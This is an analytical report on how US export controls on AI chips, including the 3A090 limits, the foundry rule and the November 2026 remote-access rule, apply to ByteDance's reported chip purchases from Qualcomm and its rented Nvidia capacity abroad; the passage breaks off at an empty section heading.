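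Qualcomm's help would also make ByteDance less dependent on Nvidia, whose chips the US and China both restrict. China's block on using them in new data centres had left ByteDance with chips it could not use, according to two employees cited in Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. Chinese suppliers can fill only part of the gap. The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) reports that ByteDance already buys from Huawei and Cambricon and was in talks with Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, in June. According to the article, Reuters' sources expected Iluvatar to ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips this year.

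It is unclear whether Beijing would welcome millions of chips from another American company. ByteDance might win approval more easily for a chip it designed itself, even if the order were in Qualcomm's name.

Qualcomm's ability to secure foundry capacity is also limited. In July it described its supply as extremely tight and announced price rises of more than 10%, according to 华尔街见闻. It will have to divide the advanced capacity it gets among chips for phones, cars, Amazon and ByteDance.

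### Price, performance, foundry and place of use

Neither Singh nor Quartz gives a price for the chips, but Qualcomm's revenue target allows a rough calculation. If ByteDance received two million chips in fiscal 2027 and accounted for the whole $5 billion, the average price would be:

$5 billion ÷ 2 million = $2,500

Amazon's share of the revenue would lower the figure. Deliveries spread over several years would allow a higher price, because fewer chips would arrive in fiscal 2027. Still, $2,500 is about a tenth of the price of an Nvidia H200, so an order for millions suggests a fairly modest chip, perhaps one that ByteDance would use in large groups. Alternatively, the number may include video processors or other small chips.

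The chip's model and performance are also unclear. Qualcomm announced two inference accelerators in October 2025, the AI200 and AI250, but the word "ASIC" suggests a chip made for ByteDance. Without the chip's speed and die area, nobody outside the two companies can calculate its total processing performance (TPP) or performance density. The number of chips is therefore a very poor guide to how much computing power ByteDance would get.

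Singh and Quartz do not say which foundry would make the chips or where ByteDance would use them. The foundry could be TSMC or Samsung, both of which have made chips for Qualcomm. Quartz mentions TSMC only as an example of a manufacturer that would have to observe the US limits. If the chips need no licence, ByteDance could install them in China, close to most of Doubao's users, or in its own data centres abroad.

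## Whether a chip made for ByteDance can stay within the rules

ByteDance can receive a custom AI chip without a US licence only if the chip is outside category 3A090 and its foundry can overcome a US presumption that the chip is in that category. The chip can probably meet both conditions if Qualcomm counts as its designer. If ByteDance counts as the designer, the foundry has had no way to overcome the presumption since November 2026, however slow the chip is.

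### The "by design" claim

The claim that the deal avoids export controls on purpose comes from The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*. The site wrote that "on current public reporting" Qualcomm's ASICs were within the US performance limits, and that ByteDance was designing its own chip to stay within them too. It gave no speed or die area for either chip.

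The public reporting was presumably Bloomberg's. According to Quartz (2026), Bloomberg wrote that the deal appeared to comply, and that a manufacturer such as TSMC would have no legal problem as long as the chips stayed under the limits. The Next Web stated as fact that the chips would stay under the limits, although neither ByteDance nor Qualcomm has published a specification.

There is better evidence that the companies intend to comply. The AI processor that ByteDance was developing with Broadcom in 2024 was also supposed to meet US restrictions, according to anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2024). According to *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026), Qualcomm was planning a range called Dragonfly in June 2026 that would include weakened AI accelerators for China. Qualcomm would be taking an enormous legal risk if it sold ByteDance millions of covered chips without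 a licence. The claim is therefore probably true of Qualcomm's ASICs, but this is an inference from the companies' incentives.

### What a chip below the limits could look like

The 3A090 limits combine total processing performance (TPP) with performance density, so the die area a designer needs depends on the chip's speed.

| 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area that keeps the chip outside 3A090 |
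|---|---|---|
| Under 200 trillion | Under 1,600 | Any |
| 200 to 300 trillion | 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Over 500 mm², rising to 750 mm² |
| 300 to 600 trillion | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Over 1,500 mm², rising to 3,000 mm² |
| 600 trillion or more | 4,800 or more | None |

The simplest choice is a chip with a TPP just under 1,600, about a tenth of an Nvidia H100's. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so a chip with a tenth of its processing power would need only about 80 square millimetres, plus some room for memory connections. Small dies are cheap to make and less likely to have defects, so such a chip would suit an order for millions at a low price.

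A faster chip needs a lot of extra silicon just to lower its density. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, is one example. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 would need at least two of the largest dies a foundry can print, and one close to 4,800 would need four.

ByteDance could instead buy more of the small chips and connect them. BIS introduced the density limit to restrict this, but the limit does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. The designer could also use 4-bit numbers, which would allow almost 400 trillion operations a second at the same TPP. Many language models still work well after engineers round their parameters to four bits.

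### Why memory speed can matter more than arithmetic

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to load every parameter the model uses at that step and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte.

Suppose a chip does 199 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. It runs a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token, so it must load 30 gigabytes and do 60 billion operations. The two limits on its speed are:

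Memory: 4,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 133 tokens a second for each user

Arithmetic: 199 trillion ÷ 60 billion ≈ 3,300 tokens a second in total

With one user, the chip generates at most 133 tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle 96% of the time. The operator can use the spare capacity by serving several users together, because the chip then loads each parameter once for all of them. At about 25 users, the arithmetic circuits are fully used.

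On the same assumptions, an H100 could generate about 33,000 tokens a second in total, ten times as many as the weaker chip. But the H100's memory is slower, so each user would get at most 112 tokens a second. A company that bought enough of the weaker chips could serve as many people without making them wait longer.

Real chips do not reach these speeds, partly because they also have to load stored data about each user's conversation. A chip cannot reuse one user's data for another, and the data grows as an agent works through a long task, which makes memory speed even more important.

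Processing a long prompt, by contrast, is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, because it can load the parameters once and work on all the prompt's tokens together. An agent that reads long documents would therefore be slow on the weaker chip, unless ByteDance used GPUs to process the prompts.

The 3A090.a and 3A090.b limits do not depend on memory bandwidth. The January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) sets a bandwidth ceiling, but only for chips that already need a licence, so a chip with a TPP of 1,599 could exceed the ceiling without needing a licence. BIS could still impose a licence requirement on Qualcomm by letter, as it did with Nvidia over the H20 in 2025.

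These chips are less suited to training. Like processing a very long prompt, training involves working on many tokens together, and it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. ByteDance would need roughly 10,000 of the weaker chips to match the arithmetic of 1,000 H100s. The larger cluster would need many more network links and would break down more often, and its chips would have to keep exchanging results throughout training. ByteDance could train models this way, but it has had better chips for training in rented data centres abroad.

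### The foundry rule

Under the foundry rule, the chips must stay under the limits and TSMC must show that they do. Bloomberg's point that staying under the limits would be enough was therefore too simple, even in May.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to rely on warning signs. A foundry was supposed to investigate if a customer ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most large AI chips use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just below 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package. Contracts could also prevent a foundry from examining the customer's design.

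BIS therefore based the new rule on things that manufacturers can verify more easily:

1. The foundry looks at its own manufacturing process. The rule covers logic chips from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, and any logic chip with three-dimensional transistors.
2. BIS presumes that such a chip is in 3A090.a and is for data centres, whatever the customer says about its speed.
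3. The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption through the identity of the designer or through the number of transistors.
4. If it cannot, it must treat the chip as covered and get a licence before sending it to a Chinese company.

The easiest way to overcome the presumption is to have an approved designer design the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025, including Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek, the three chip designers that ByteDance has reportedly approached. An approved designer can attest to the chip's TPP and performance density, so that its actual performance, rather than the presumption, determines whether it is a covered chip. A company with a Chinese parent cannot join the list, because BIS thinks such a company could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

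Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers low-risk. According to the law firm WSGR, an authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in BIS's Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which are mostly US allies. It cannot be located in China or have a Chinese parent. It must also give the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS. This status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that date, a company will keep the status for only 180 days from when it applies to become an approved designer.

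Any other designer's chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Because a package can hold several dies, whoever packages the chip must attest to the number of transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packagers must do both. The list includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, as well as specialists such as Amkor and ASE.

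Nobody actually counts the transistors. The rule multiplies the die area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A typical 5-nanometre process, the kind ByteDance was reportedly planning to use in 2024, fits about 140 million, which gives a maximum area of:

30 billion ÷ 140 million ≈ 214 mm²

A chip with a TPP under 1,600 fits easily into that area. A faster chip is too big, because it needs more than 500 square millimetres to pass the density test, and 500 square millimetres at 5 nanometres counts as 70 billion transistors. So for a designer without approved or authorised status, the two sets of limits together rule out nearly every chip with a TPP above 1,600 on a modern process.

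The Semiconductor Industry Association identified several gaps in the rule in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). It asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no work but help the foundry produce an even surface. It also pointed out that a packager has to attest to the finished chip before receiving the parts. Finally, the association requested an exemption for prototypes, which are often made on a wafer shared by several customers. Without that exemption, the presumption would apply even to ByteDance's first samples.

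### What changed in November 2026

The 19 November rule kept the presumption but removed ways for some designers to overcome it. BIS wrote that it wanted to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries.

According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor count if the designer is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which now have to become approved or authorised. According to the newspaper, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, keeping each chip's transistor count below the limit, and having the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan.

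| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm, Broadcom or MediaTek | Attests to the chip's performance | No change |
| Taiwanese company with no Chinese parent | Authorised status or transistor count | No change |
| Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | Transistor count | Must become an approved designer |
| ByteDance or one of its subsidiaries | Transistor count | No way to overcome the presumption |

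The change greatly affects ByteDance's own chips. When ByteDance was talking to Samsung in February, Samsung could have produced a small enough chip, packaged it and attested to its transistor count without anyone needing a licence. Now Samsung would need one even for a chip far below the performance limits.

BIS would probably refuse, because its January 2026 concession covers only chips already on sale in the US, and ByteDance does not sell its chips there.

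The presumption also covers ordinary processors. ByteDance's planned central processing unit (CPU) may have a low TPP, but a foundry would almost certainly make it on a process more advanced than 16 nanometres. Large server CPUs often have more than 30 billion transistors, so its transistor count might not have helped even before November. Chen reported that Qualcomm was helping to secure foundry capacity, but that capacity is of little use if the foundry cannot ship the chips.

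BIS allowed an extra 30 days for some shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The extension would not cover chips still in production. If ByteDance is the designer of the video processor Reuters described in June, the foundry now needs a licence to deliver it.

### Who counts as the designer

Lawyers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agree that the available ways of overcoming the presumption depend on the designer's location and parent company. It is much less clear who the designer is when two companies share the work. When BIS added definitions of five terms to its regulations in January 2025, including the terms for foundries and packagers, it did not define "designer".

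If Qualcomm designs an ASIC and sells it to ByteDance, Qualcomm is clearly the designer, even if ByteDance told it what the chip should do. If ByteDance completes the whole design, including the layout, and Qualcomm only places the order, ByteDance is fairly clearly the designer, and Qualcomm's name on the order should make no difference.

Bloomberg reported that ByteDance had already designed a chip, which may fall somewhere in between if ByteDance wrote the design in code and left the layout to Qualcomm.

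One can reasonably argue that this would make Qualcomm the designer. BIS wanted someone trustworthy to vouch for the chip's performance, and an engineer who did the layout knows the chip well enough to do that. Qualcomm could also lose its approved status if it gave false figures.

BIS's stated aims, however, make ByteDance more likely to count as the designer of a chip whose main design it had finished before Qualcomm became involved. In 2025 BIS wanted to make it harder for Chinese companies to order advanced chips through others, although its concern was intermediaries that might lie about performance. Its November aim was broader and closely fits a Chinese company having its own design made in Taiwan with American help. A careful foundry would ask BIS for an advisory opinion before starting production.

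Which company counts as a chip's designer has rarely mattered for American customers. For example, Google develops its AI chips with Broadcom, and both Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, are approved, so TSMC does not need to know which of them is the designer.

The rule also did not settle whether the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies count as approved, so the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to treat them that way. If engineers at Alphawave, now part of Qualcomm, did most of the design, the foundry might need to know whether Qualcomm's approval covers Alphawave.

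Qualcomm might also try buying the finished chips in Taiwan and reselling them. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so Qualcomm could classify the chips by their actual performance. But US rules generally treat a shipment passing through one country as an export to its final destination. A foundry that knew the chips were for ByteDance would take a serious risk by treating Qualcomm as the only recipient.

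The safest arrangement for ByteDance is to have an approved company design the chip from the start. Reuters' sources described something close to this in June, and the custom chips that Prior reported ByteDance was close to buying from MediaTek might qualify in the same way. But ByteDance would have less control over the design and might not own all of it.

### Technology and help from Americans

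Qualcomm would have to exchange design files and technical advice with ByteDance, and US export rules cover technology as well as chips. A company needs a licence to send China technology for developing or producing a covered chip. Controls are usually much lighter on technology for chips outside 3A090.

It is harder to tell which files Qualcomm may share if it sells ByteDance a weakened version of a more powerful chip. Some of the files might be just as useful for building the full version, and BIS could then treat them as technology for a covered chip. Qualcomm could reduce the risk by delivering finished chips and withholding the files.

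BIS also restricts how "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) may help China's chip industry. The main restriction concerns support for factories in China that make advanced chips, so it would matter if ByteDance had its chip made by a Chinese foundry. It does not seem to cover Qualcomm engineers who help ByteDance have a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea, as long as neither the chip nor the technology needs a licence.

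How ByteDance uses the chips could create another licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's controls on items for supercomputers in China, revised in 2023, can apply even to chips below the 3A090 limits. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within about 1,180 cubic metres. A large cluster of GPUs could reach that, but a cluster of ByteDance's ASICs is less likely to, because an inference chip can do nearly all its work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and needs few circuits for longer ones.

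BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advised chip designers, foundries and packagers to consider raising their concerns. They could ask BIS to define "designer". Until it does, Qualcomm and its foundry would have to decide how much of ByteDance's chip Qualcomm must design before they can treat the chip as Qualcomm's.

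## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send covered chips to a large data centre that rents them to companies with a Chinese parent. The rule applies regardless of who owns the chips, so ByteDance can no longer avoid the need for US permission by renting Nvidia's best chips. A data centre counts as large once it gives such companies computing power equal to about 334 Nvidia B200s. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia has more than 100 times as many.

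BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS may still revise it.

### What the supplier has to know

The new control is in section 744.24 of the US export regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that covered chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP. It also covers related software and technology, and servers containing the chips. The same control applies to access by companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

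In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and a court can infer it from a person's decision to ignore the evidence. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Aivres, which supplies Aolani's servers, could hardly claim not to know about ByteDance after the Wall Street Journal reported the arrangement.

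A supplier's liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale. Suppose a server maker sells machines to a Norwegian data centre that has only Japanese customers, and a year later the data centre rents them to ByteDance. The server maker has not broken the rule, but the data centre now needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved, because the rule also covers later changes in how the chips are used. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

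Suppliers also can't rely on the usual exemption from US export rules for foreign-made products, which for most destinations applies when controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of a product's value. The remote-access rule has no such threshold, so a covered American chip remains controlled even when it is a small part of a foreign-made machine.

### How small the threshold is

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the number of chips that fits under the threshold is:

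12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

A data centre could rent up to four whole 72-chip Nvidia racks to ByteDance without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. Four racks have a combined TPP of about 10.4 million, and five have about 13 million. At the Malaysian cluster's price of about $69,400 per chip, 333 chips cost roughly $23 million.

| Chips reported for ByteDance | Combined TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
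|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: 36,000 B200s planned | 1,296 million | 108 |
| Indonesia: 7,000 B200s under discussion | 252 million | 21 |
| Norway: 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero wrote that the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). That is true of data centres built around Nvidia's newest chips, but a local cloud company with a few racks could stay below the threshold.

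It is harder to say whether the threshold is too low for its purpose. BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, which it fears could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a version of the H100 with the same TPP. About 758 of those chips fit under the threshold, and they could do the same work in around 3,700 hours, or five months. So a company could still train a model like V3 without a licence, but the leading models of late 2026 take far more computing.

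TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not seem to matter. A Chinese company renting 300 B200s for five years would stay under the threshold, but one renting 400 for a week would exceed it.

BIS was less clear about whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer at a data centre or to all of them combined. If ByteDance and Tencent each rented 200 B200s at the same site, neither would exceed the threshold, but together they would. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. A cautious operator would count both customers' chips together.

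### When two data centres count as one

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could divide a big cluster among several buildings and keep each under 333 chips.

Training a large model across several sites would almost certainly link them, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Inference is less clear. If one operator ran ten sites and sent each user's question to the least busy one, it would be balancing workloads, and the sites would probably count as linked. But ByteDance could rent 300 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and distribute the questions itself. No operator would then be running a unified system, and the operators might not know about one another.

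Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from their other computers. It also said the industry should send BIS comments on the threshold and on how sites are counted together.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for nearly all shipments of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to places where the chips are not allowed to go. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

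Two days before the rule came out, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) reported, citing The Information, that it would cover seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, which the final rule left out. Norway's omission helps Nscale, which can keep buying chips for its Norwegian site without a licence unless a large share of them is for Chinese companies.

Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt from the five-country requirement. In return, BIS wants monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has published instructions for the reports and warned that they may change.

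The exemption does not cover the remote access control. Oracle could send B200s without a licence to its own data centre in Malaysia for American customers, but its supplier would need a licence if Oracle planned to rent more than 333 of them to ByteDance.

| Covered chips sent to | Licence for remote access? | Licence for the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator renting 36,000 B200s to ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
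| Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| American operator in Malaysia with only American customers | No | No, with monthly reports |
| American operator in Malaysia renting 1,000 B200s to ByteDance | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Norwegian operator renting 2,304 B200s to ByteDance | Yes | No |
| Norwegian operator renting 300 B200s to ByteDance | No | No |

Even if Aolani drops ByteDance, its suppliers still need a licence for every new covered chip they send to Malaysia, because Aolani is not an American company. Renting the chips to an American customer such as FriendliAI might help, because the exemption covers American "end users" as well as buyers, but BIS may regard Aolani as the end user.

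BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case and consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with the US, according to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), a Huxiu article by a Chinese legal commentator. BIS will also decide on remote access case by case, whereas it normally refuses to license chips that ByteDance wants to own outside China. On paper, then, ByteDance still has a better chance of renting B200s abroad than of buying them.

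### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after promising to do so. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement for the strongest chips. Licence requirements based on destination now apply to the countries covered before January 2025 and to the five new ones.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which gives the US authority over chips made abroad with American technology. This part survives because the remote-access rule would be much weaker without it. If that authority again covered only certain destinations and buyers, a B200 shipped from Taiwan to a British company's data centre in Norway might be outside US control.

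The repeal also removed the export category for the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models. A company that trains a model in Malaysia no longer has to consider that category before sending it to China.

### The deadline for existing services

A data centre that was already giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to BIS, an operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions".

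The word "future" probably reflects a limit on BIS's power. The export regulations cover shipments and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a data centre starts renting its chips to ByteDance, BIS can treat the change of use as a transfer. But if the data centre was already renting them to ByteDance before the rule, their use does not change on 17 February, so a transfer is harder to identify. BIS can still block the operator from getting more chips, which would be a serious threat to a company that needs new ones every year or two.

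The operator has to obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. Aolani or Nscale could apply in December and still have no answer by the deadline. It is unclear whether BIS would act against a company whose application was pending.

The 90 days apply to services already running, so they don't help with servers that have yet to arrive. Any part of the Malaysian cluster that Aolani had not received by 19 November needs a licence before delivery, apart from some shipments already on their way that could arrive within 30 days. The cutoff gave Chinese companies a reason to act quickly once they knew a rule was coming. According to 황, Reuters reported on 12 November that large Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad. Chips serving them by 18 November would have qualified for the 90 days.

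Companies that break the rule face the usual penalties for violating US export controls. According to Huxiu, the maximum civil fine for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a shipment worth $480 million, the size of the loan that banks paused in November, the maximum would be $960 million. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from trading in anything covered by US export rules. Huxiu calls this the most severe penalty, and it could put a company that only rents out Nvidia chips out of business.

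### What TikTok can keep doing

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance because TikTok uses AI to choose the videos each person sees. A data centre could apparently use thousands of covered chips for this without a licence under section 744.24.

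ByteDance's other AI work is less likely to qualify. A chatbot, a video generator such as Seedance or an AI agent is not a recommender system. A system that chooses which advertisement to show somebody probably is one, since it makes much the same calculation as one that chooses videos. Moderation is harder to classify because it removes videos instead of recommending them, but a company may use the same model for both purposes to understand what is in a video.

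The same B200 can recommend videos at one time of day and train a language model at another. An operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer was doing, and few operators inspect their customers' programs. The operator could ask ByteDance for a written promise about how it would use the chips, or rent it machines set up only for recommendation, but it is unclear whether either would satisfy BIS.

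The exemption also does not remove the other licence requirements. If TikTok wanted to buy B200s for its data centre in Brazil, the seller would still need a licence because TikTok's parent is in China. If a Brazilian company bought the chips and rented them to TikTok for recommendations, its supplier would need a licence because Brazil is one of the five countries. The exemption is therefore most useful for rented chips in places such as Norway and Finland.

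### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS presented the rule partly as a continuation of existing law, under which suppliers already needed a licence to ship covered chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If chips for a data centre with one Chinese tenant count as shipped "for" that tenant, some earlier arrangements, including the one in Malaysia, may also have needed a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about such deployments open to challenge.

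The best argument against BIS comes from its own earlier opinions. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that, before November 2026, export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence.

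BIS could reply that the opinions cover the service an operator provides, while the parent-company rule covers the earlier shipment of chips to the operator. On that reading, an operator might have been free to rent out chips that its supplier should not have sent without a licence. The distinction is reasonable but would be hard to apply. Most operators buy chips with particular customers in mind, and neither the 2023 rule nor the May 2026 guidance specified how much of a data centre a Chinese tenant had to occupy before the chips were "for" it.

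BIS's other statements also count against a broad reading. It described the November controls as "new restrictions", which it would hardly have needed if existing law already covered most rentals. It has also given existing operators 90 days to get a licence and has not mentioned penalties for what they did before. An ordinary rental from an operator with many customers was almost certainly legal. The legality of a cluster ordered for ByteDance alone is less certain, though BIS would struggle to punish a supplier for relying on opinions it had left in place for 17 years.

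### What the rule leaves out

Chips below the 3A090 limits do not count as covered chips, so ByteDance can rent or buy any number of them abroad. They include the ASICs it is reportedly buying from Qualcomm, if those are as slow as press reports suggest. The November changes affect the ASICs only through the foundry that makes them.

Smaller rentals are also free of the remote-access requirement. Ten unconnected sites with 300 B200s each would give ByteDance 3,000 chips, more than it is known to rent in Norway. The chips would be of little use for training one large model but would work well for running models that answer users' questions. In Malaysia or Singapore, an operator would still need a licence to receive the chips, so splitting up the capacity works only in countries where no such licence is required. It would also cost more, because ByteDance would have to deal with many small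 suppliers.

A bigger gap may be that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. BIS refers to "overseas" data centres in its summary of the rule, but its detailed description covers them "wherever located". The rule probably applies only overseas, because it controls exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and the export regulations use the last of these terms only for foreign countries. If Nvidia sells chips to Oracle in Texas and Oracle rents them to ByteDance, nobody has exported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country.

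It would be odd to restrict a Chinese company's use of 334 chips in Norway but not its use of 10,000 in Texas, because BIS's stated concern is the models that Chinese companies could train, and the chips' location does not matter for that. The US government can at least inspect a data centre in Texas and order its owner to stop, and smugglers would have to get the chips out of the US before they could take them to China.

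### Who wrote the rule, and why it came out in November

When BIS released the rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. BIS normally writes the export controls it enforces, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written.

The explanation is probably a dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC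 News, 2026). President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The Commerce and Justice departments defended themselves in a joint statement, saying that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company a month later.

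*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the affair, but officials had started preparing it earlier. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was finishing the rule and that the rule could help it answer its critics. The scandal may well have determined the rule's timing and strictness, although the idea was much older.

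BIS still decides on the licences, even if other parts of the government wrote the rule. Since it will consider each application separately, it could approve most of them or almost none without changing the regulations.

### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). According to The Information's reporting, cited by 황, Nvidia had long opposed tighter controls on data centres abroad, and the rule might be a sign of the company's declining influence in Washington.

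Nvidia has since told partners in Southeast Asia that its halt in shipments there is temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

Governments in the region have mostly tried to show Washington that they can be trusted. Huxiu reports that Singapore is seeking trusted access to the chips, that Indonesia has promised to carry out the rule, and that Malaysia is considering a law to make data centres disclose who operates them and which GPUs they import. They have good reason to cooperate, because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed include import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

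The effect on the rental market was quick. By 25 November, rental prices for Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, had fallen, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, citing Bloomberg). The chief executive of Liquid Compute said the data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". The lower prices suggest that many operators expect to lose their Chinese customers, or at least don't want to wait for BIS to decide.

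Garcia Herrero expects lenders and Chinese AI companies to lose most, because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market. Suppliers can depend heavily on one customer. DayOne received 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters took to be ByteDance, according to 황. In October, weeks before the rule, DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in Johor. A developer like DayOne can rent its buildings to someone else, but any new tenant that isn't American will also need a US licence to fill them with covered chips.

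### A law on remote access

Congress may give BIS more direct power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend US export controls to the use of chips over a network. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports leave China free to reach American technology "through the cloud". The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not.

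Section 744.24 restricts rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips that a data centre receives and any later change in their use. The bill would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself. BIS could then act against an operator that got its chips years ago, and might also be able to cover data centres in the United States. A statute would be harder for a later administration to drop than a rule, but BIS would still decide how strictly to use the power.

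Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and having the Commerce Department track where chips go. These proposals deal with sales and smuggling more than with rentals. Any bill that has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Lawler would then have to reintroduce his.

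## How much each route adds, and the argument over allowing it

The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.3 billion. A million chips just under the US limit of 1,600 TPP each would have about 1.6 billion. The second figure is hypothetical, because nobody has published the speed of the chips ByteDance is reportedly buying from Qualcomm. The rented Nvidia chips would be much better for training new models, while the weaker chips would mainly be useful for running finished ones.

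Supporters argue that allowing both routes earns American companies money and leaves Washington with some control. Critics reply that a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. The evidence supports the critics more clearly on rentals than on weak chips.

### Computing power by route

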